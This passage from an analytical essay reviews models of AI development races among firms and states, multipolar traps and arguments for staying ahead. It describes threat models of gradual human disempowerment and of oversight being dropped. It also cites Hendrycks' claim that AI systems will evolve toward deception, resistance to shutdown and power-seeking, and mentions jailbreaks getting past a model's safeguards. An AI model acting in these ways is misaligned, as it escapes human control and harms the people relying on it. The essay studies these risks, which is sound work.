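The model has so far assumed that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. But AI companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, and the model can include this as a lag *L* between building a system and deploying it. Until deployment, the system earns nothing, endangers nobody and is invisible to the rival. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing therefore builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can react. The rival never closes that lead, even if it then races too.

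A long enough lag therefore makes cheating worthwhile. With α = 0.30 and β = 0.20, the formulas give these limits:

- At a hazard of 0.10, the firms can sustain pacing if the lag is at most 5.8 years.
- At 0.06, the limit is about one year.
- At 0.05, any lag at all breaks the arrangement.
- Above the upper cutoff of 0.15, no lag is long enough to break it.

Hidden progress matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile. The limits in years come from invented rates, so if profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, the limit of 5.8 years would fall to seven months.

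Firms could shorten the lag by committing to reveal their internal progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests an embedded outside evaluator such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an organisation that tests frontier AI systems. This gives Amodei's proposal a clear purpose, because a company has less to gain from a sprint if it knows that its rivals will soon notice. Assuming that a system is harmless until release probably understates the problem, since an internal system could also escape control or be stolen.

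### When faster news makes matters worse

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never start again. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier further, so it ends once both firms have stopped. Even if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they stop too late. If profits grow at α = 0.30 and shrink at β = 0.20, as before, and the hazard rises over time, the firms would do best to stop together when the hazard reaches 0.10 a year. But neither stops until it reaches 0.30, because each weighs the danger against the growth it would get if its rival stood still, even though the rival is advancing too.

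A firm that stops first earns less and less while its rival continues, and the danger remains until the rival notices and stops too. If the average delay before a rival notices is too long, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, which makes disaster certain.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. If the firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, the chance that two sensible firms race forever falls quickly as trust increases.

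Faster news about a rival's actions reduces the downside of stopping first, because a sensible rival will soon follow. It also reduces the downside of continuing until there is proof that the rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

One numerical example in the paper shows how these effects can conflict. Racing leads to disaster after one year on average (treating the model's unit of time as a year), and each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is sensible. If news of a stop takes more than 2.3 years on average, the firms can still stop together. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A firm can risk stopping first only if news takes less than about seven months. A government that made monitoring somewhat better could therefore make the outcome worse.

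### Why other models warn against openness

The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that openness can make a close race more dangerous. That warning and the case for embedded evaluators concern different kinds of information:

| Model | What rivals learn | Can they respond later? | Effect of openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How able each team is at the start | No | More danger in a close race, less when the gap is wide |
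| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The same, but luck also affects who wins | No | Less danger unless small leads are decisive |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | How fast each firm is advancing | Yes, by changing speed | Restraint is easier to sustain |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Whether a firm has stopped | Yes, by stopping too | Restraint is usually easier, but can become harder at moderate trust |

In the first two models, a team can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up, because the race ends before anyone can reward restraint or punish a breach. In the two later models, firms keep earning profits as long as they avoid disaster, so a small lead does not decide the whole outcome, and firms can adjust their later choices to what they observe.

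History has examples of both effects. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957. The United States had not made speed a priority in its satellite programme, but the public launch showed how close the contest was, and the Americans put a satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and assembled six weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. But openness about nuclear capabilities helps under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states such as Argentina and Brazil accept inspection and get access to civilian technology. These states are so far behind the nuclear powers that a race would be futile.

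That bargain may also benefit the leader. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) cites work by Stafford and Trager, who found that a leader with a clear advantage can gain by sharing some technology with a weaker rival if the rival leaves the race in return. The leader no longer benefits from this exchange if the two are nearly level.

An evaluator might avoid some of the danger by reporting a company's conduct and keeping its ranking private. If the evaluator certified only that a company had stayed within an agreed pace, rivals could decide whether to keep to the agreement without a company in second place learning how much safety it must give up to take the lead. This works only if the agreed pace itself does not reveal too much and all sides trust the evaluator.

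### Would states choose a moratorium?

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to two states deciding on a moratorium on superintelligence. A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses removes its own risk but loses speed. The result depends on four variables:

- **The capability gap, Δ.** This is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard. On the same scale, a pause costs a state 0.15.
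- **The winner's advantage, *W*.** At 0, losing safely is as good as winning, and at 1 the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*.** This is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe win, which counts as 1. It can be greater than 1.
- **Technological uncertainty, σ (sigma).** The higher it is, the more easily the weaker side can win by luck.

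Let *s* = 0.85 be the safety of a racing state, let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ measure how much its extra speed helps, and let *q* be a state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice. A state that expects its rival to pause will pause too if

*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1.

If it expects its rival to race, it pauses only if

*C* ≥ *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1.

For two evenly matched states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if they consider a catastrophe less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, where a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. A smaller prize lowers both thresholds, to 0.8 and 5.9 if *W* is 0.7. More uncertainty also lowers them, to 0.8 and 2.2 if σ is 0.2, because extra speed is less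 likely to decide the race.

A lead can undermine a moratorium. If *C* is 2, two evenly matched states could sustain a joint pause. If one state instead leads by 0.2, the leader pauses whatever the other does, but the laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. A leader that wanted a stable moratorium would need to offer the laggard something or reduce the value of winning.

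The 15 percent risk is an assumption based on surveys. In those surveys, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, while median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent. If racing gave the same speed advantage but carried only a 5 percent risk, the threshold for a joint pause between the evenly matched states would rise from 1.6 to 6.8.

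The formulas also treat a moratorium as a slower, perfectly safe race. When both states pause, one still wins the prize, and each has a 50 percent chance if they are evenly matched. A real ban on superintelligence would deny the prize to both, so a government that expected to win, or wanted the technology for its economy, could reject a ban even where the model predicts that it would pause. Because somebody always builds superintelligence in the model, σ does not really represent doubt about whether it is possible.

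Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' and the public's estimates of *C* are rising. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers, American opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that several governments founded after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. This evidence shows growing concern but doesn't measure how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival. Since then, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan has emphasized the gains from winning. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge other simplifications, including a single decision by each state, no domestic politics and the same estimate of *C* on both sides.

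### Firms that doubt the danger or cannot wait

Firms act on their estimate of the hazard. In the earlier example, two firms facing a true hazard of 0.10 might both think it is 0.02. Each would then value a permanent race at 14.3 and see no reason to pace, although the race is worth 6.7 at the true hazard.

Impatience weakens restraint by making firms less willing to wait for safety to catch up. If the discount rate *r* doubles from 0.15 to 0.30, the longest pause worth making at a hazard of 0.10 shrinks from 3.2 years to 1.5. When the hazard is constant, however, the discount rate does not affect either cutoff, so impatient firms can still pace if they start at the threshold.

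Impatience does more harm when danger builds up gradually. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point with each year of racing. If firms have a discount rate of 15 percent, either pacing or racing could be stable. Above about 21 percent, only racing would be stable, because most of the danger would come in years that the firms discount heavily.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises a similar objection about states. It describes defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) as a future one. In its formula, a state values its own capability minus its rival's, with the rival's capability weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. A state that slows down alone always loses by this measure, so both give up some safety. But the formula has no term for a disaster, so shared danger cannot restrain either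 state in this model. The formula may fit a government that fears losing this year far more than a catastrophe in five years, but it is not evidence that governments think this way.

The two firms may also disagree about the hazard. Suppose the first believes it is 0.02 and the second believes it is 0.10. The first firm will race even if the second paces. The second would pace if the first did too, but it does better by racing than by slowing down alone, which loses it 0.15 a year. If the second firm believed the hazard was 0.20, it would slow down alone while it was ahead, but that would keep both firms safe only until the first caught up.

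## The view that many competing actors can produce an outcome none of them chose

In the two-firm models, a firm's goals and beliefs determine whether it races. Some writers think these matter much less when there are many competitors, because a few will adopt a faster way of working whatever the others think of it, and will grow at the expense of those that refuse. The faster way can then spread through a whole industry even if most people in it dislike it. These writers call such a contest multipolar, meaning it has several powerful actors and none controls the outcome.

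Suppose companies making up half of an industry have a person approve every major decision and grow by 20 percent a year. The other half let AI systems decide alone and grow by 50 percent a year. The careful companies' share of the industry falls from 50 to 44 percent after one year and to about 10 percent after ten, even though they are all still growing and no company has changed its policy.

### How the argument developed

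In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2014) collected examples of what he called multipolar traps. In each, people competing for one thing can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value, and once some do, the rest have to follow or lose. *Notes From Moloch*, a selection from the essay, lists overfishing among the examples. Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone hates it, and answers "Moloch", after a demon in an Allen Ginsberg poem. He treats the system as a person because doing so makes it obvious that no person is in charge.

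Alexander also explains why such traps have not already destroyed everything people care about. Spare resources leave room for some waste, physical limits make some sacrifices pointless, and people can coordinate. An employer gains nothing by making staff work 24 hours a day, for example, because they would collapse. Technology weakens these protections, since a machine can work all night. Alexander doubts that an authoritarian society could escape the trap, because less restrained foreign rivals would probably outcompete it. He puts his hope in what he calls a Gardener, an entity that would pursue human values and be powerful enough to end the competition.

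Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) extends the argument to non-human minds. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), Alexander describes the book's multipolar future, where billions or trillions of digital agents are in Malthusian competition, meaning their numbers grow until each earns barely enough to survive. Because a digital worker costs little to copy, wages would fall towards the cost of running one more copy, which could be less than a human needs to live on. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, the digital workers might not even be conscious if consciousness did not help them earn wages. Bostrom compares the result to a Disneyland with no children. He had already warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* that the rise of intelligent life is not a strong reason to expect evolution to keep producing good results.

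The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a similar story about ordinary companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The companies buy software to help their managers and eventually become a "production web", a chain of automated firms that supply one another and need nothing from people. AI takes over management before engineering in one version and after it in another. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, which would otherwise abandon them for digital currencies. In every version, the companies eventually use up resources that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

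Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when somebody drops out, and agent-agnostic because it does not matter who does which part. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon rejoins them. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that the structure of a market, including monopolies, regulation and unions, explains such outcomes better than the conduct of particular firms.

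Critch says little about why harmful aims would spread among the companies' AI systems. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, attributes the spread to natural selection. An AI agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help a system spread at people's expense, whether or not the system intends this. He expects deception, resistance to shutdown and the pursuit of power to spread in the same way.

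Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AI systems become selfish. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because they could not work without them:

- **The economy.** About 60 percent of US GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumers spend about 70 percent of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, most of that money stops going to workers.
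- **Culture.** A belief that ruined its followers used to decline with them. If AI systems can also create and spread beliefs, a harmful belief no longer needs healthy followers.
- **States.** Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have to keep enough people willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to one that lives on oil, which can afford to listen to its citizens less.

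Kulveit and colleagues question the common expectation that one of these systems will correct another. If a government redistributes income that the market no longer pays in wages, they argue, citizens who live on state payments have less power over the state, so the problem moves from the economy to politics. People might then stay rich but lose their influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford food and land.

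### A few developers a few months apart

A multipolar race could involve just a few companies. Suppose four developers are within three months of one another, and each uses its own AI systems to speed up its research.

1. **People still do most of the work.** An experiment takes ten days: eight for the work and two for people to review it. A developer that skipped the review would be 25 percent faster, but all four think that the review is worth the delay.
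2. **Review becomes the bottleneck.** AI cuts the eight days of work to two, while people still need two days to review it. A developer that skips the review is now twice as fast as one that keeps it. Hendrycks expects overseers to give up their checks after months or years in which they found nothing to correct. A developer can still refuse, but it will run half as many experiments as a rival that gives in.
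3. **AI systems design their successors.** Some of the best new designs are ones that people cannot interpret. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts it as selfish behaviour when an AI helps people build such systems, because people lose some control over what comes next. A developer can limit itself to designs that its staff understand, at the price of a weaker product.
4. **Nobody can check the newest systems.** Research now runs at four times its original speed. A developer that pauses for three months gives up what used to be a year of progress, and if it was three months ahead, it loses its whole lead. It still owns the computers and can switch the systems off, but it would be giving up its most valuable product because of a suspicion that it cannot confirm.

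None of the four companies set out to build a system it could not understand. They dropped each check when it began to hold them back too much, which happened because the rest of the work had sped up. An agreement is still possible on this path because only four companies would have to join. If all four stopped together, each would lose time and revenue but keep its position relative to the others. Agreement becomes harder at the last stage, when outsiders may be no better than the developers at judging what the systems can do.

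### Many firms and states hand over decisions

On the other path, most of the companies buy AI and do not build it. Combining the accounts of Critch, Hendrycks and Kulveit and colleagues gives five stages:

| What happens | Who could still stop | What stopping would cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems advise managers and then start to replace them | Any company | Slower and more expensive decisions than its competitors make |
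| Companies give AI systems open-ended goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire | Any company, by requiring human approval | Lost deals as well, because automated partners will not wait |
| Automated companies trade mainly with one another | A national government | Growth and exports, as companies move to countries with looser rules |
| States rely on AI for tax revenue, administration and defence | A large group of states acting together | Revenue, and military strength compared with states outside the group |
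| People depend on automated companies for food, housing and power | Perhaps nobody | In Critch's story, a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them |

The more each actor would lose by stopping, the more actors have to stop together. A company that requires human approval at the first stage risks losing some market share. By the fourth stage, a government that acted alone would weaken its country without changing what happened elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies might then be those whose people have the least influence. They expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it.

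*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from widespread use of AI to people who have no work and cannot afford what they need to survive. Much of the remedy it proposes comes late on that path, when society manages how it adopts AI and meets people's needs. By then, people may already depend on the state in the way that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

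This path does not require any developer to cut back on safety. Every AI system could do what its user asked and people could still lose control, because the harm comes from how the systems interact. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. That figure is his personal judgement and is not derived from his stories or the argument from selection.

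### Do AI developers evolve?

Hendrycks takes his test for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. It requires that members of a population vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. The companies that build them meet the conditions less well.

Developers vary in how they test their systems and what they are willing to release. They also keep many of their practices from year to year and copy what works for others. But a chief executive can change a company's policy in a day, while an animal cannot change its genes. Differences in survival are the weakest part of the analogy with natural selection, because only a few companies develop frontier systems and investors can keep a lagging one in business for years. Selection needs many competitors and many rounds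 to have a predictable effect, and among four companies, one resignation or lucky discovery could matter more than selection does.

AI systems undergo a form of selection, because developers build new models from old ones, replace them quickly and drop those that customers do not want. But people do much of this selecting, and they can select for safety, as farmers bred cattle to be docile. Hendrycks replies that buyers reward systems that seem useful, whether or not they are. People who know too little to check an AI's answers may give higher ratings to those that match their expectations. Where buyers cannot judge safety, selection would therefore favour systems that only look safe.

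Hendrycks also argues that competition has already eroded safety. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers have since moved to deep learning, where systems learn from data in ways their makers only partly understand. This shows that developers gave up transparency for better performance. It is weaker evidence that careful developers lost out to careless ones, because rule-based programs could not do most of what today's models do.

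The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the mathematical basis for his argument, shows when intentions matter. It gives the change in the average of any trait *z*:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *w* is how much each member of the population grows, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The first term is selection, which is negative if members with the trait grow more slowly. The second term accounts for members changing the trait themselves.

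In the earlier industry, let *z* be 1 for companies with human approval and 0 for the others. The growth factors are 1.2 and 1.5, so *w̄* is 1.35. In the first year, selection lowers the careful share by 5.6 percentage points, and the second term is zero because no company changes its policy. If a fifth of the careful companies copy their rivals at the end of the year, the second term lowers the share by another 8.9 points, to 36 percent. If a law instead makes a quarter of the automated companies bring back human approval, the second term adds 13.9 points, and the careful share rises to 58 percent. Deliberate policy changes can therefore have a larger effect than selection, whether they lower or raise the careful share, so the structural account is strongest where nobody can make competitors change together.

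The speed of selection depends on how much faster the careless companies grow. If they grew by 25 percent a year instead of 50, the careful share would take about 54 years to fall to 10 percent, instead of about ten. That would leave plenty of time for laws to change. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on a history blog, makes a similar point about the Malthusian trap. World population has grown more or less continuously since farming began, so "the Malthusian long run is so long that it almost doesn't matter", although particular regions did experience population pressure. Hendrycks expects AI to shorten the long run, because software can go through many generations in one human generation.

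*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people remained better at some essential tasks, companies and states would still need them.

The argument also depends on competitors being completely selfish, and they may not be. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander's essay, argues that the outcome changes if people are 95 percent selfish instead of 100 percent. Whether such a small difference is enough depends on how many people are harmed. In the two-developer table, going fast raised a developer's payoff by 2 and lowered its rival's by 5. A developer that gave other people's losses 5 percent of the weight of its own would count its rival's loss as only 0.25, so it would still race. But if going fast also harmed a thousand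 other people by 0.1 each, the developer would count the total harm as 5.25, more than its gain of 2, and would hold back. Developers that held back would still grow more slowly, though, so they could become a smaller and smaller part of the industry.

### What has stopped such a drift before

British textile mills in the early nineteenth century employed young children for very long hours. An owner who stopped alone would have had higher costs than his competitors. Parliament restricted child labour in cotton mills in 1819, but it provided no effective inspection, and many owners ignored the law. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited the hours of older children and created a government inspectorate. Evasion continued, but an owner who obeyed could now expect his British competitors to face the same rule.

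Every fishing fleet off Newfoundland needed the cod to last, but any fish that one crew left in the sea could end up in another crew's nets. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles, which gave it the legal power to limit the catch across almost the whole fishery. But government scientists overestimated the stock, and ministers did not want to put voters out of work. By 1992 the cod had almost disappeared. Canada closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. Governments that rely on AI for growth and cannot measure how much influence people are losing would be in much the same position as Canada was before the collapse.

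A monopoly can delay selection for a while, because a company without serious rivals does not have to adopt every faster method. Hendrycks describes how Microsoft protected its browser, Internet Explorer, by preventing users from removing it and requiring it for certain websites. People still left for better browsers, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. One reader of Critch's post objected that his stories leave out this kind of delay, since large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may resist automation. The reader thought more detailed scenarios could answer most of these objections. Delay could matter a good deal if legislators used it, though a monopoly over advanced AI would also give one company great power.

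### How to tell it from a two-player race

In a two-player race, each side responds to a particular rival. If A and B are in an assurance game and each can verify that the other is being careful, both slow down and the race ends. The structural account predicts that a third company would then move ahead and take their customers. It also differs from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which adding teams usually increases the danger but each team still chooses its own level of safety.

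Similar conduct by all the leading companies would not show which explanation is right, because two players in a prisoner's dilemma behave alike even if their values differ. Critch's restaurant example suggests a better test, which is to see what happens when somebody leaves the group. If the leading developers made a verified pause and the companies behind them slowed down too, fear of particular rivals was probably driving the race. If the followers kept their speed and customers moved to them, that would support the structural account. The result would be hard to interpret if the followers stayed behind only because they could not build such systems without copying the leaders.

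For the slower path, researchers could compare industries. If the structural account is right, companies with many competitors will hand over decisions to AI sooner than companies with few, even if their managers have the same opinion of AI. A monopoly might also automate to save money, so the speed of automation alone would be weak evidence. The most informative cases would be companies whose managers recorded that an AI system was not reliable enough to decide alone, but let it do so anyway after a competitor had done the same.

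## The view that a careful developer or state must stay ahead

A company that refuses to hand its decisions to AI has little influence if its share of the industry falls to a tenth. Some people who fear the race therefore conclude that careful competitors should stay near the front, where they can affect how it goes. Anthropic makes this argument about companies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it about nations in 2024. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed instead that states deter one another from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage any project that tries.

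### How a race to the top would work

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. It means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to make other companies adopt them. His argument has four premises:

1. Many companies and countries can build powerful AI, so one company's absence would not stop it.
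2. The danger depends heavily on how developers build and test their systems.
3. A successful, careful company can get its rivals to adopt safer practices.
4. It does more good this way than it does harm by adding to the competition.

Amodei's evidence for the third premise comes partly from recruiting. Many of the people Anthropic has hired joined because of some responsible practice. When a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

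Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, likes this story but worries that candidates may cite X to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it. The method works best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily copy. A company might publish a safety report to attract a few good researchers, but it is much less likely to delay a new model by six months for them.

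In March 2025 Amodei gave another example at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Anthropic was the first developer to publish a responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter security and release measures as models become more dangerous, and he said the other companies followed within a few months. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have arrived at some of the same features independently because they faced similar regulatory pressure. Nobody knows what they would have done without Anthropic.

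### What a careful entrant adds to the race

The fourth premise is the weakest. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the field by being ahead. He has not measured either effect, and both would be hard to measure.

In Gan's scenario, a third company raises the probability of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent, and a fourth raises it to 81. As a rough guide, a careful company's example would have to cut the danger by 29 percent to undo the harm of its entry if it is the third to enter, but by only 7 percent if it is the fourth. The argument for joining is therefore stronger in a crowded race, where one more competitor adds less risk.

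Anthropic's defenders can reply that the race would have happened anyway. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back a model shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, partly because it did not want to start a race. He thinks the decision had real commercial consequences. The race began anyway after ChatGPT's release, which supports the defenders' reply and shows that one company's restraint did not hold back its rivals.

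Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic is running two races at once, a race to superintelligence and a race to the top, and draws other companies into both. He does not think the exchange is worth it, because he considers even Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate". He also says a company can run the race to the top from second place or a tie for first, and Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, though less powerfully.

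How far a careful developer falls behind matters a great deal. Amodei says that recruits chose Anthropic because of its practices. They could still do so if its best model were three months behind. A company two years behind would probably lose many of them, along with the customers who pay for its research. It would also have weaker systems to study. In his September essay, Amodei compares studying the dangers of advanced AI on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. These are good reasons to stay near the frontier, but they do not require a company to push it forward.

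### A national lead as time to be careful

Aschenbrenner makes the case for nations in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its premises are these:

1. Superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage.
2. China can catch up with the United States, and an authoritarian government could use superintelligence to conquer others and to make its own rule permanent.
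3. No treaty will hold while the race is close.
4. Building superintelligence safely may require a long delay at a critical moment, which only a country with a comfortable lead can afford.
5. The United States would use its lead for that purpose.

Aschenbrenner supports the first premise with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people, while between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis died. He expects AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be equally decisive. If AI improved itself very quickly, a few months might be enough.

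He writes that the arms control agreements of the 1980s were stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country could win outright by secretly breaking an agreement. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology in exchange for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference.

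The lead is also supposed to make development safer. Aschenbrenner argues that with a two-year lead, the United States could, for example, delay for six months to check that it could control its systems and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, he expects that it would race without pausing.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case for a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly through restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. It argues that close competition would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments afraid to regulate, and that China will be more willing to discuss safety if the United States is far ahead. In 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that he saw no conflict between worrying about a race and supporting export controls, because the race he feared was between two equally matched rivals. But a large lead can also break a joint pause,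 as it does in Roussel and colleagues' model.

A lead provides extra time only if the rival cannot steal the leader's work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a framework with five levels of computer security, the highest of which would protect a company against a determined attack by a major state. Experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft would be easy and wants the companies to lock down their research quickly. If they failed, China could obtain the finished system during the six-month delay and run it immediately.

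Racing for a lead can also lead a hesitant rival to race. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs, a state gets 3 if its rival holds back, whether or not the state races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never the worse choice if the rival's decision is fixed. Holding back can be better only if it makes the rival less likely to race. For example, if the rival is 90 percent likely to race against a state that races, holding back is better when it lowers that probability below 60 percent. Other payoffs would give a different threshold, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree with Aschenbrenner largely about whether restraint can have this effect. He assumes that China will make an all-out effort once it understands the stakes, whereas they think that American conduct can still affect China's choice.

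### Why a leader would spend its lead

The fifth premise is the weakest part of Aschenbrenner's argument, because his chapter explains why a leader would be able to slow down but not what would make it do so.

Suppose a country is 12 months ahead, and each month of delay lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, a reduction the country values at 1. If winning by a day is as good as winning by a year, the country loses almost nothing from delay until its lead is nearly gone, so it spends close to 12 months on safety. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves this way. But if the country values the military power from each month of remaining lead at 2, it gives up none of its lead. Aschenbrenner's first premise makes the second case more likely, because he values a long lead for the dominance it brings as well as for the safety it allows. A government that shared his view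 would slow down only if it thought each month of delay reduced the danger enough to justify the shorter lead.

Companies have made similar promises before. OpenAI committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that the team never received the promised share. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Anthropic would recognise that point, or why it would then stop.

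Such a promise would be more credible if the leader stated in advance which test results would make it slow down, and for how long. The leader would also need to let outsiders see the results and give someone else the power to penalise it if it carried on anyway. A government could put the conditions into law, and a company could put them into contracts with its investors. The best time to do this is before anyone knows who will lead, because a competitor that knows it is slightly behind has less reason to agree.

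Embedded evaluators could provide part of the necessary evidence. Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic and OpenAI's decision to let evaluators in, but reports that the companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Past sacrifices are also evidence. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. This makes his promise more believable than one from a company that has never given up anything, although the stakes will be much higher near superintelligence.

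### When every competitor thinks it is the careful one

A company or country that argues it must stay ahead believes it would handle advanced AI better than its rivals would. Its rivals can believe the same about themselves. If they all act on that belief, they all speed up, even if none of them is reckless or dishonest.

Suppose four equally matched developers each have a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster if they win. Each thinks its own chance is 10 percent and each rival's is 20. Rushing adds five percentage points to a developer's risk. Each calculates that the danger is 17.5 percent if all four are equally likely to win (the average of one 10 and three 20s), but only 15 percent if it rushes and is certain to win. So each rushes to protect the world, nobody's chance of winning changes, and the true danger rises from 15 to 20 percent.

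Rivals seldom trust a state or developer just because it considers itself responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, observe that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to one of Amodei's essays, accuses him of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another. American supporters of export controls, for example, see them as a way to buy time for safety, but a Chinese official could reasonably see them as an attempt to keep China weak.

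Competitors are not all equally careful. Anthropic points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests after a common trick for getting around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These differences are real and outsiders can check them, but they concern misuse by customers and are little evidence of which country would keep control of a superintelligence.

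Aschenbrenner also says he favours democracies because he does not know which values are right, and democracies have ways to notice and correct their mistakes. This is a better argument than national virtue, since it holds even if American officials are no wiser than Chinese ones. However, a race puts some of that advantage at risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that racing encourages secrecy, while public debate and democratic control need openness and time.

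### Holding rivals back with the threat of sabotage

If no state trusts another to lead, each has a reason to stop the others from getting too far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Unlike Aschenbrenner's plan, it does not depend on anybody having a lead or spending it well. As Hendrycks and Khoja restate it, the argument runs as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone.
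2. Other states would rather risk a confrontation than allow this.
3. They are able to prevent it, because frontier projects need huge data centres and fragile supply chains, and most have poor security.
4. A state that expects sabotage will therefore avoid the most threatening kinds of development, above all AI research that runs without people.

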